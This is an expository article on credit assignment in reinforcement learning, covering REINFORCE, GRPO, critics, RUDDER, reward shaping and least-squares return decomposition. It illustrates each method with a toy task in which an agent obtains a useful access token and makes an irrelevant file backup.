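# Hindsight credit assignment, return decomposition and counterfactual contribution methods in reinforcement learning

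## The credit problem in long episodes, and an example to test methods on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Often the reward comes late. A chess program may be rewarded only at the end of the game, for winning, and a language model at a command line may run thirty commands before an automatic test passes or fails the result. Training then has one number for adjusting thirty decisions, only some of which mattered. This is the credit assignment problem, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

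A widely used way of training language models gives every action in a successful run the same credit, including actions that contributed nothing. Since 2018 researchers have tried several ways to assign credit more accurately. Return decomposition predicts the final reward from the sequence of steps and divides the prediction among them. Hindsight methods compute how much knowing the outcome changes the probability of each earlier action. Counterfactual methods compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

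Credit assignment matters a good deal for agents that acquire resources during a task. An agent may learn to obtain an access token that lets it do the job. It may also learn to copy its files first, because it happened to do so in the runs that succeeded. Good credit assignment would reinforce obtaining the token but not copying the files, so this example is a fair test of any method.

### Episodes, returns and advantages

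An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run of the agent on a task, a sequence of alternating states and actions that leads to a final outcome. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Here it is a neural network with parameters θ. The return R is the sum of the rewards in an episode. In most of what follows, there is a single reward at the end. Credit is the signed weight that training uses to make a past action more or less likely.

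Three averages describe how well things stand partway through. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent goes on following its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

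A task with two choices makes these quantities concrete, and it is small enough to work through by hand. An agent has a job to finish on a protected system. It first requests an access token or does not, with probability 0.5 each way. It then makes a backup copy of its files or does not, again with probability 0.5, whatever it did before. Success pays 1 and failure pays 0. The chance of success is 0.8 with the token and 0.2 without it, and the backup has no effect at all. (The word-pieces that a language model reads and writes also go by the name of tokens. In this example "token" always means the access token.)

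The value at the start is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Requesting the token has an action value of 0.8 and so an advantage of +0.3, and going without has an advantage of −0.3. At the backup choice, the value is 0.8 or 0.2 depending on whether the agent has the token. Making the copy or skipping it doesn't change that value, so both options have advantage 0.

A useful acquisition is the gaining of a resource, permission, tool or piece of information that raises the expected return under the current policy. An incidental habit is an action that recurs in the agent's episodes without changing the expected return. The first definition specifies the current policy because an acquisition's value depends on what the agent does later. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a key, which is worth nothing if the agent never goes on to open the door. Likewise, an access token becomes a useful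 acquisition only once the agent's later behaviour includes presenting it.

The advantage also shrinks as a good action becomes routine. Having the token raises the chance of success by 0.6, however often the agent requests it. But if the agent already requests it 90% of the time, the starting value is 0.74 and the advantage of requesting it is only +0.06. An action the agent always takes has advantage zero, however useful it is, because the policy's usual behaviour already includes it. So a small advantage does not show that an action is useless, which can only be judged by comparing the action with the alternative.

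Comparing actions within a state also guards against the common mistake of scoring actions by how often they appear in successful episodes. Suppose the agent made backups 90% of the time when it held the token and 10% of the time when it did not. Episodes with a backup would then succeed 74% of the time and episodes without one 26%, so the backup would look very helpful even though its advantage within each state is still zero.

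### REINFORCE and the baseline

Policy-gradient training adjusts θ in the direction that raises the expected return, J(θ). Writing P(τ) for the probability of episode τ under the current policy, the expected return is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇ log P(τ)

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and its logarithm is a sum of the two. Only the policy's part contains θ, which leaves

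∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

In practice, one runs some episodes, multiplies each episode's return by the sum on the right, and averages the results. This is REINFORCE, from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992). The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true gradient, and computing it requires no model of the environment. Williams also noted that the episodic version is especially slow because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

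For a yes-or-no choice whose probability p is set by a single adjustable number (the logit), the gradient term is 1 − p when the agent takes the action and −p when it does not. In the token task these values are +0.5 and −0.5, so an episode in which the agent takes the token, makes the backup and succeeds pushes both choices up by 0.5. But the average push on the token choice is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, while the average on the backup choice is 0 because backups are as common in failures as in successes.

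Two refinements reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. One drops rewards that came before the action, since the action cannot have influenced them. OpenAI's introductory course Spinning Up proves in its *Extra Material* that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It does not reduce the noise when a task's only reward comes at the end.

The other refinement subtracts a baseline b(s) from the return. This costs nothing on average because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

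Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = 0

The baseline may depend on the state, the time step or anything earlier, but Stanford's *Policy Gradients* course notes stress that it must not depend on the action just sampled. The natural choice is the value V(s). Each action's credit is then R − V(s), and its average, given the state and the action, is the advantage. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, though the true advantage is not known in practice.

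In the token task, a baseline of 0.5 halves the variance of the update to the backup choice, from 0.125 to 0.0625 per episode. The average update stays at zero, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the backup habit, but any single episode will still shift the habit one way or the other.

### GRPO, and four episodes scored

A baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for language models, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), objected that the critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to train one to be accurate at every position when only the last receives a reward. GRPO does without a critic. It samples a group of G outputs for the same question and scores output i by

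Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every word-piece in the output gets that one score. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. The paper also tried a version in which a separate reward model marks each reasoning step, so sharing one score across the output is a choice, though it is the version that needs only a final answer to check. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ, which otherwise changes how much different groups count.

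Suppose a group of four episodes on the token task has a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Episode | Token | Backup | Reward | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | yes | no | 0 | −1 |

The agent made the backup in episodes 1 and 2, so the scores for making the backup sum to +2. It took the token in episodes 1, 2 and 4, so the scores for taking the token sum to +1 + 1 − 1 = +1. Because the scores in a group sum to zero, the −p terms cancel, and these totals equal the updates to the two logits, apart from the learning rate and the averaging over episodes. From this group, GRPO reinforces making the useless backup twice as much as taking the useful token. This happens because in episode 4 the agent took the useful token but had bad luck, and it happened not to make a backup.

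This misranking is sampling noise. The backup occurs with probability 1/2 in every episode, whatever the reward, so with the four rewards held fixed, its average total over the agent's possible choices is exactly 0. The token appears in 80% of successes and 20% of failures, so its average total in groups with two successes is +1.2. The token's +1 above was close to its average, while the backup's +2 was due to chance. The backup outscores the token in about 11% of groups of four and in roughly one in ten thousand groups of 64. The errors also cancel over many groups, while the token's credit remains.

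That cancelling assumes that the policy stays roughly the same while the groups accumulate. Williams discusses a simple two-action learner whose average movement is always toward the better action, but which can still settle permanently on the worse one. He likens it to a random walk on a slope with a wall at each end, where the walker can hit the wrong wall before the slope has had much effect. Smaller steps make this less likely.

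### Bias, variance and the length of the episode

A gradient estimate can be wrong in two ways. Bias is the gap between its average and the true gradient. Variance is the scatter around that average. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error for a batch of B episodes as

squared error = (bias)² + V / B

where V is now the variance of a single episode's estimate. More data shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse of the two for this reason: even with unlimited samples it can steer training to a poor solution.

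On this account, GRPO's uniform credit is better than it looks. The group mean includes the episode's own reward, which, without the division by σ, scales the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G but doesn't change its direction. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that with the division, GRPO still recovers the true direction as the group grows, with a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/G. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO's variance approaches that of an ideal estimator in the same limit. However, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that once training discards groups in which every reward is the same, since they provide no learning signal, the remaining scores misstate the true advantage of right and wrong answers. Dividing by σ rescales this error but doesn't remove it. In the token task, the error affects only the size of the credit, because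 the backup is still a fair coin flip in every remaining group and its average credit is still zero.

The main problem with uniform credit is variance, which grows with the length of the episode. Wei and colleagues prove that for a final reward between 0 and 1, the variance is at most proportional to the number of actions. In the token task with the 0.5 baseline, the token choice contributes 0.04 to the variance of each episode's gradient and the backup choice contributes 0.0625. Each further idle choice adds 0.0625 to the variance and nothing to the true gradient. With thirty idle choices instead of one, the ratio of variance to squared gradient rises from about 4.6 to about 85, so training needs nearly nineteen times as many episodes to estimate the gradient's direction equally reliably. In a GRPO group of sixteen, a given idle choice outscores the token about 3% of the time, so with thirty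 idle choices, about one per group does so on average.

Thirty steps is a realistic length. In the command-line tasks on which Wei and colleagues trained a small language model, episodes averaged 26 to 30 turns and ended in a single reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 47 credit-assignment methods for language models, puts agent episodes at 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to a million tokens. Choosing the right programming interface and formatting the output then receive identical credit. Zhang also reports that Wang and colleagues found agents trained this way can collapse into repetitive behaviour, very similar to the backup habit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a signal too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

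Wei and colleagues measured the effect of episode length in simulated control tasks, sampling some two million episodes to estimate the true gradient accurately. Lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 actions raised the ratio of variance to squared gradient from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot and from 13 to 533 for a pendulum.

A critic is the established remedy. It credits an action with the change in estimated value that follows it, plus any reward received:

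δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

With the true values, taking the token gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 in every episode, whatever the outcome. The backup is the last choice before the reward, so its credit depends on the luck of the outcome. For an agent holding the token, that credit is +0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure, which averages to zero. But a real critic is a trained network with errors, so relying on it introduces bias. Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation adds up later δ terms with declining weights, and a parameter λ sets how much to rely on the critic rather than the observed return.

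The results of Wei and colleagues fit this trade-off. On the command-line tasks, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 episodes, and the two methods tied at 2,048. Each setting had only one training run, but over a thousand runs on control tasks and mathematics showed broadly the same pattern. Given enough episodes, uniform credit catches up with a critic in many settings. But agent episodes take a lot of compute, so a method that credits the right token from fewer episodes would be useful.

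### Time as a stand-in for cause

The simplest way to reduce variance is to discount, which means multiplying a reward that arrives l steps after an action by γˡ, with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Some tasks have a real preference for early reward, but Schulman and colleagues use γ only to reduce variance. They define the response of a reward to an action as the expected reward l steps later given the action, minus the same expectation without knowing the action. The advantage is the sum of these responses over all later steps. Discounting weights each response by γˡ, so it effectively ignores effects that take much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps to arrive, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

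Discounting is harmless if the effects of actions die out quickly. The effects of acquisitions tend to come later, since an agent gets a token in order to use it later. In a longer version of the example, the agent requests the token 200 steps before the end and makes the backup 10 steps before the end. With γ = 0.99, the token's advantage falls from 0.3 to 0.04. The backup's advantage is still zero, so discounting does not reward making it on average. But the noise on the backup choice keeps 90% of its size while the signal on the token choice keeps only 13%, so in any one batch the backup is much more likely to get more credit than the token request than it was without discounting. Running more episodes does not recover the token's lost credit, because the loss is bias.

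Pignatelli and colleagues describe the same weakness in the many methods that use recency to assign credit. These methods reinforce actions close to the goal because they are close to it, even when one much earlier action determined the outcome. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) call this using time as a proxy. They consider it a reasonable rule of thumb, since causes are often near their effects, but argue that an agent could learn something better from its own experience. They propose a ratio that compares an action's probability given what happened later with its probability under the policy. The ratio equals 1 when an action is irrelevant to the outcome, however recent the action was.

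## RUDDER: moving a late reward to the steps that changed the forecast

A year before Harutyunyan and colleagues, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) at Johannes Kepler University Linz dealt with delay differently, by moving the reward itself. *RUDDER* (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards") trains a network to forecast an episode's return while the episode is under way, then rewards each step by the amount the forecast changed at that step. If a token request raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.3.

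An action value Q(s, a) is the expected immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. When a task gives a reward only at the end, the immediate part is zero until the last step, so nearly everything the agent has to learn is in the later part. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that temporal-difference methods, which update the value of each step from the estimate for the next, need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay to correct their bias. Monte Carlo methods, which average whole returns, don't have this bias. But the paper also proves that a noisy late reward adds variance to their estimate for every earlier state that can lead to it, and the number of such states can also grow exponentially. To avoid these problems, RUDDER aims to make the expected later reward zero, so that an action's value is just its average immediate reward.

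### Why moving the reward keeps the best policy

A reward redistribution spreads the return of each episode over its steps in a new way without changing the total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if each episode also has the same expected return in both. Any redistribution produces a process that is strictly return-equivalent to the original.

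By Theorem 1 of the paper, redistribution does not change which policies are optimal. The proof is that a policy's expected return is the sum, over all episodes, of each episode's probability times its return, and redistribution changes neither the probabilities nor the returns. Every policy therefore has the same expected return as before.

The theorem holds for bad redistributions as well as good ones. One could assign the whole reward of every successful episode to the backup choice, whether or not the agent made the backup, and requesting the token would still be the best policy, though training might be slow. However, the theorem concerns only the total reward of an episode, so its guarantee does not cover a learner that uses only some of the rewards in an episode.

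### The optimal redistribution

For a given redistribution, hₜ is the expected redistributed reward at step t, and κₜ is the expected sum of the redistributed rewards after step t. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if κₜ is zero at every step, so that no action changes the expectation of any later reward.

Theorem 2 shows what such a redistribution must look like. Suppose the agent has just taken action aₜ. The episode's total is the same as before, so the rewards paid so far plus those still expected must equal the original action value:

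Q(sₜ, aₜ) = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ + κₜ

If κ is zero at every step, subtracting this equation for step t − 1 from the one for step t leaves

hₜ = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

So the reward at each step must equal the difference between consecutive action values. Conversely, if every reward equals this difference, the later rewards add up to the last action value minus the current one. The expected value of that sum is zero because action values stay constant on average while the agent follows its policy and no original reward arrives.

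The reward at step t now depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. The new process is therefore not a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which a reward depends only on the latest step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a reward of the standard kind cannot in general bring κ to zero, so they use a process whose rewards may depend on the history.

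RUDDER's Theorem 3 explains why the redistributed reward is useful for training. In a given state, the average redistributed reward for an action is its original action value minus an offset that depends only on the state. This follows because the policy depends only on the current state, so the chosen action gives no further information about the previous step. The offset is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when one compares them. The advantages are therefore the same as in the original task, and an agent can estimate them by averaging immediate rewards.

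When the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the action value is the probability of success. The optimal redistribution then gives each step a reward equal to the change in that probability.

### The token and the backup

The token-and-backup task is of this success-or-failure kind. In an episode where the agent requests the token, makes the backup and succeeds, a perfect forecast runs 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 1. The token request earns 0.3, the backup earns 0, and the remaining 0.2 is luck, since even an agent with the token fails one time in five. The opening 0.5 is the same in every episode. (RUDDER's formulas add it to the reward for the first action, whichever action that is, so it makes no difference to the comparison between actions.)

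The luck has a place of its own. After the last action, RUDDER adds one more reward, the actual return minus the final forecast, which brings the total back to what the episode really earned. Here are the four episodes on which GRPO gave the backup twice as much credit as the token:

| Episode | Opening forecast | Token choice | Backup choice | Final correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
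| 1 and 2: token, backup, success | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | 1 |
| 3: no token, no backup, failure | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4: token, no backup, failure | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

In episode 4 the bad luck goes into the correction, and the token still gets 0.3. If the learner weights each choice by its own immediate reward, the update to the token choice is +0.15 in all four episodes (0.5 × 0.3 with the token, −0.5 × −0.3 without it), and the backup's update is always zero. With a perfect forecast the estimate has no variance, so a single episode gives the exact gradient, which REINFORCE takes many episodes to find.

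This redistribution depends on the forecast, which the agent has to learn. Like the advantage, the forecast depends on the current policy, so requesting the token earns no reward until the agent has learned to present it.

### How the forecast is learned

RUDDER turns credit assignment into a prediction problem by training a network to predict a finished episode's return from its sequence of states and actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues then measure how much each step contributed to the prediction. They distinguish this from the prediction's sensitivity to a small change in the step, which can be zero even when the step mattered a great deal. They consider three ways of measuring contributions and prefer the simplest, in which the network predicts the final return after every step and each step's contribution is the change from the previous prediction. The other two, integrated gradients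 and layer-wise relevance propagation, use information from later in the episode, which makes the resulting rewards noisier.

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent plays episodes with its current policy. In some of them it explores more widely for a stretch while avoiding actions that look very bad, so that it lives long enough to meet delayed rewards.
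2. Episodes whose return the LSTM predicted badly go into a small store, the lessons buffer. Training draws more often on those with the larger errors. Episodes played by human experts can go in as well.
3. The LSTM trains on the buffer to predict the return at every step.
4. The differences between consecutive predictions become the new rewards, and a standard learning algorithm trains the policy on them.

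The third step has a difficulty that the paper calls explaining away. In most tasks, the last state records what matters. If the final screen shows that the agent holds the token, a network can predict the outcome from that screen alone, without detecting when the agent obtained the token. All the credit then goes to the last step and none to the token request.

The remedy is to feed the LSTM the changes between consecutive steps instead of the states themselves. An indicator for "has the token" is then 1 at the step where the agent gets the token and 0 at every other step. The LSTM has to store the event when it happens to use it later, and the prediction changes at that step. The theory assumes that these changes are statistically independent, so that no later change reveals an earlier one. For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues used the difference between consecutive frames together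 with the current frame, so some explaining away is still possible.

They also argue that using an LSTM matters for idle steps. A feedforward network has no memory, so it must predict the expected return anew from each state and action. Its errors vary from step to step, and the difference between consecutive errors becomes a false reward. An LSTM stores something only when a step gives strong evidence that the expected return has changed. Otherwise its memory and prediction stay the same. Consecutive predictions also use the same stored information, so their errors tend to be similar and to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

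This property is useful for the backup because a step gets zero credit by default. But it is only a tendency, and an LSTM will also store the backup if backups happen to correlate with success in its training episodes. Later return-decomposition methods have the same problem.

### A forecast that is wrong about the backup

Suppose the forecast is right about the token but rises by 0.05 whenever the agent makes a backup. In the successful episode, the forecasts are now 0.5, 0.8, 0.85 and 1. The token receives 0.3, the backup receives 0.05, and the final correction falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Whether the backup gains anything depends on which rewards the learner counts.

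One kind of learner credits each action with all the redistributed rewards from that action to the end. For the backup, the sum is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. For an agent that skips the backup and succeeds, it is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. After a failure both sums are −0.8. The error has cancelled exactly, in every single episode, and the reason is general. If gₜ is the forecast after step t and R is the actual return, the rewards from step t to the end add up to

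(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) + … + (R − g_T) = R − gₜ₋₁

where T is the last step. Only the forecast from before the action remains, and it can't depend on an action that the agent had not yet taken. So RUDDER with whole returns is REINFORCE with the forecast as its baseline. No error in the forecast can bias it, but the luck of the outcome is back as well.

The other kind of learner uses only the immediate redistributed reward, as Theorem 3 allows and as the paper proposes for policy gradients. It credits making the backup with 0.05 and skipping it with 0. The correction comes after the last action, so it doesn't affect the update to the backup choice. The average update to that choice is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per episode, one twelfth of the token's 0.15. This average always has the same sign, so more episodes strengthen the agent's preference for backups. If the error persisted and training followed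 the average update, the agent would be making backups in about 75% of episodes by the time it requested the token in 98%.

Theorem 1 does not prevent this, because it applies to a learner that counts every reward in the episode. Theorem 3 applies to a learner that counts only the immediate reward, and it requires the redistribution to be optimal. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that non-optimal redistributions still ensure correct learning, but this applies only to the first kind of learner.

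The paper offers several options in between. One spreads the final correction evenly over all the steps. In the token task, each of the two choices then receives half the correction, so half of the backup's false 0.05 remains. In a thirty-step episode, 29/30 would remain. Another option adds later rewards with declining weights λ, λ², λ³ and so on. With λ = 0.9 and the correction arriving thirty steps after the backup, 96% of the error remains. A third option estimates κ, the expected later reward, and adds the change in κ to each step's reward. In the token task, κ after a backup is −0.05, which cancels the error if the estimate is accurate. But estimating κ again requires learning expected future rewards, which RUDDER was designed to avoid.

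The method has low variance because the learner ignores later rewards, which keeps the luck of the outcome out of its updates. But this also means that later rewards can't correct false credit.

### Reward shaping and the critic

Redistribution has an older relative. Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds to each reward the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and the potential Φ is any function of the state. Along an episode these terms cancel in pairs. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result: the return of an episode of T steps changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) and nothing else. The starting potential does not depend on the policy, and the final one vanishes in an endless discounted task or if one sets it to zero at the end of the episode. Shaping therefore keeps the optimal policies, for much the same reason that redistribution does.

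The shaping terms cancel only in the total, a point that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes in correcting a common misstatement. An agent that walks in a circle can earn a positive shaping reward on individual steps, but the discounted sum still reduces to the same boundary term, so the agent can't raise its return by looping. Like the backup's false 0.05, these per-step rewards are harmless to a learner that adds up the whole episode but misleading to one that looks at each step alone.

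Timing also matters when the potential depends on the action. In look-ahead advice, the current action's potential is subtracted from its return, so different actions lose different amounts. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back when it chooses an action. The guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy is easy to lose here. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how a 2015 method for turning any reward function into an action-dependent potential was later found to be able to change the optimal policy. RUDDER's forecast also depends on the action, but RUDDER subtracts the forecast from the previous step, and the related look-back advice has the same form.

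Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of redistribution and see its main weakness as keeping the original reward. With most potentials, the learner still has to propagate that late reward back to the early steps. But if the potential is the exact value function, shaping also brings the expected later reward to zero, as they note in passing. In the token task, it would give 0.3 for the token and R − 0.8 for the backup, which are the critic's credits from the previous section.

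A critic with accurate values and RUDDER with an accurate forecast therefore agree on average and differ in where they put the luck. RUDDER's reward for a step can be split into two parts:

hₜ = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the current action, and the second is the luck in the transition into the current state. A critic's δ contains the same advantage plus the luck that follows the action. If a server sometimes refuses token requests at random, a critic assigns the resulting drop in expected return to the request. RUDDER assigns it to the next choice, where it is the same whether the agent makes the backup or skips it. Neither method biases the agent on average, but both add noise. RUDDER does better after the last action, because the luck of the outcome goes into a separate correction that isn't assigned to any action.

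This closeness raises the question of whether RUDDER is more than a critic with a memory. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers asked for a comparison with generalized advantage estimation, noting that it too can be read as reward shaping. Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept that their LSTM is in one sense a value function, but they answer that the changes in its forecast become useful before the forecast itself is accurate. Early in an episode the outcome is still very uncertain, so a network is slow to learn to predict it. Later, less is left to chance, and the prediction errors there train the LSTM to store the decisive event when it happens. The forecast then jumps at the right step even while its level is still far off.

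They report that they first tried to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function, which failed. They add that RUDDER solved one of their test tasks while the LSTM's early predictions were still too poor for that purpose. They did not include those results in the paper, so this part of the case rests on their description.

### Three artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks, each to expose the weakness of a rival family of methods. The agent keeps a table of action values and picks a random action 20% of the time. It counts as having learned a task once it reaches 90% of the best possible return or, in one task, settles on the better option. The main text reports 100 trials for each length of delay.

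In Grid World, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode. The agent can walk to it and try to defuse it, which works half the time and brings a large reward at the end. But each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away a small reward, so the immediate rewards favour moving away. RUDDER learned the task in fewer episodes than Q-learning, Monte Carlo and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay. The appendix describes the redistribution used here as optimal. If that means it was computed exactly, the result shows how much a good redistribution helps but gives little evidence about whether an LSTM can find one.

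The Choice is closer to the token and the backup. Only the first action matters. It decides which half of a branching tree the agent enters, and a small bonus makes one half better. After that, the agent moves at random regardless of its actions, and the states it visits change the final reward by large amounts that cancel on average. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes on average, Monte Carlo 10,900 and Q-learning 66,000. With a delay of 35 steps, RUDDER needed about 3,900, Monte Carlo 50,000 and Q-learning 383,000.

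The Trace-Back task compares RUDDER with reward shaping. The agent moves on a grid for 20 steps, but only its first two moves affect the reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. Each shaping method was tested with three versions of its potential, derived from RUDDER's redistributed rewards and forecasts. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to learn the task, using the best version of each shaping method.

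| Method | Delay 6 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER, two variants | 727 and 996 | 906 and 1,186 | 1,049 and 1,159 |
| Look-back advice | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Reward shaping | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Q-learning with traces | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

The paper's most impressive result is that RUDDER's learning time hardly changes with the delay. Of its two variants, the one that runs Q-learning on the redistributed rewards was faster at the shorter delays. That variant counts later rewards, so the speed does not depend on ignoring them and comes mostly from moving the reward close to its cause.

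On Trace-Back, doubling the delay from 10 to 20 steps makes Q-learning about four times slower, which fits quadratic growth rather than the exponential advantage the paper describes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also left Monte Carlo out of this comparison, though they say in the appendix that it solves the task very fast. The comparison therefore tests RUDDER only against methods that pass value back step by step. In a separate run of the same task with policy gradients, RUDDER on top of PPO beat PPO with generalized advantage estimation, the comparison that the NeurIPS reviewer had wanted.

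In two of these tasks nearly all the actions are idle, so they nearly test whether RUDDER can distinguish an acquisition from a habit. But the experiments measured how soon the agent learned the right opening moves and did not record how much credit the idle moves received.

### Atari games

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games, with 3 random seeds per game and 200 million frames of training. They tuned the settings for PPO alone and used the same settings and exploration scheme with RUDDER.

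RUDDER trained the policy on a weighted mix of advantages from the original and redistributed rewards. The weight on the redistributed one depended on how well the LSTM's last prediction in a sequence matched the actual return, and fell to zero if the error exceeded 20% of the maximum possible. This guards against an LSTM that predicts badly overall, but it does not catch a forecast that rises by 0.05 at the backup and drops by 0.05 at the next step. The final prediction would be perfect, yet the backup would gain credit and the next step would wrongly lose the same amount.

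RUDDER learned faster than the baseline on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. These margins are thin. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about one time in eight, and one as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The stronger evidence comes from four games that the paper singles out because high scores in them depend on a delayed reward more than on immediate rewards or extensive exploration:

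| Game | PPO, final score | With RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Bowling, the points arrive only at the end of a turn, more than 200 frames after it began, and RUDDER moved them to the actions that steer the ball. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that must surface to refill its oxygen, which earns no points by itself but keeps the game going. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER redistributed reward to the upward move for oxygen. In Venture, it redistributed reward to entering a room with treasure and then to approaching the chest.

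The RUDDER paper attributes most of the failures to the LSTM. In Hero, the network produced spurious rewards, and the final score was 15,068, compared with 32,383 for plain PPO. In Double Dunk, the problem was explaining away. In Qbert, the LSTM had overfit to the first levels. These diagnoses come from inspecting games, and the paper doesn't measure how often irrelevant actions received credit. Still, Hero shows that false credit occurs in practice and that the safeguards did not always contain it.

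The paper warns that redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals". It adds that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, since training the LSTM takes extra time, and that LSTMs have problems with very long sequences. To work around the last problem, the Atari experiments trained the LSTM on stretches of about 500 steps, cut off learning signals after 128 steps, and used an ordinary value estimate for what came after each stretch. Several later methods drop the running forecast and fit a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the return, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes.

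## Later return decomposition: proxy rewards, memory and causal graphs

The most direct way to fit a reward to every step is least squares. A network assigns a number r̂(s, a), the proxy reward, to each pair of state and action, and training adjusts the network until the proxy rewards in an episode add up to its return. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write the loss as

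L = E[ ( R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ) )² ]

where the average runs over stored episodes. A standard learning algorithm then trains the policy on the proxy rewards, which replace the real reward altogether.

Least-squares decomposition lacks RUDDER's final correction, so errors in the predicted return do not cancel. If the prediction is too high for episodes with a backup, the agent learns to make backups. Errors in dividing the predicted return among the steps still cancel for a learner that counts every reward. Such a learner learns correctly even when the network has put the token's reward on the wrong step, as long as the prediction is right for every kind of episode.

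The method also assumes that a return is roughly a sum of separate contributions, such as the distance a robot runs, an example from Ren and colleagues. An access token fits this assumption less well because it earns nothing until the agent presents it. A network can still represent this if the later state records that the agent holds the token. A more serious difficulty is that a thousand-step episode provides only one number for fitting a thousand proxy rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and warn that some solutions fit the returns well but do little to guide the policy.

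### A habit that goes along with the token

In the earlier example, the agent makes the backup in 90% of episodes with the token and 10% of episodes without it. Episodes with a backup succeed 74% of the time and those without one succeed 26% of the time, even though the backup has no effect.

A return model that misses the token credits the backup with the whole gap of 0.48, not far below the token's true effect of 0.6. It might miss the token because the observations it reads leave it out, or because the network hasn't yet learned to recognise the request. The false credit is the token's effect multiplied by the difference in how often the token is present, which is 90% of episodes with a backup and 10% of those without:

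0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48

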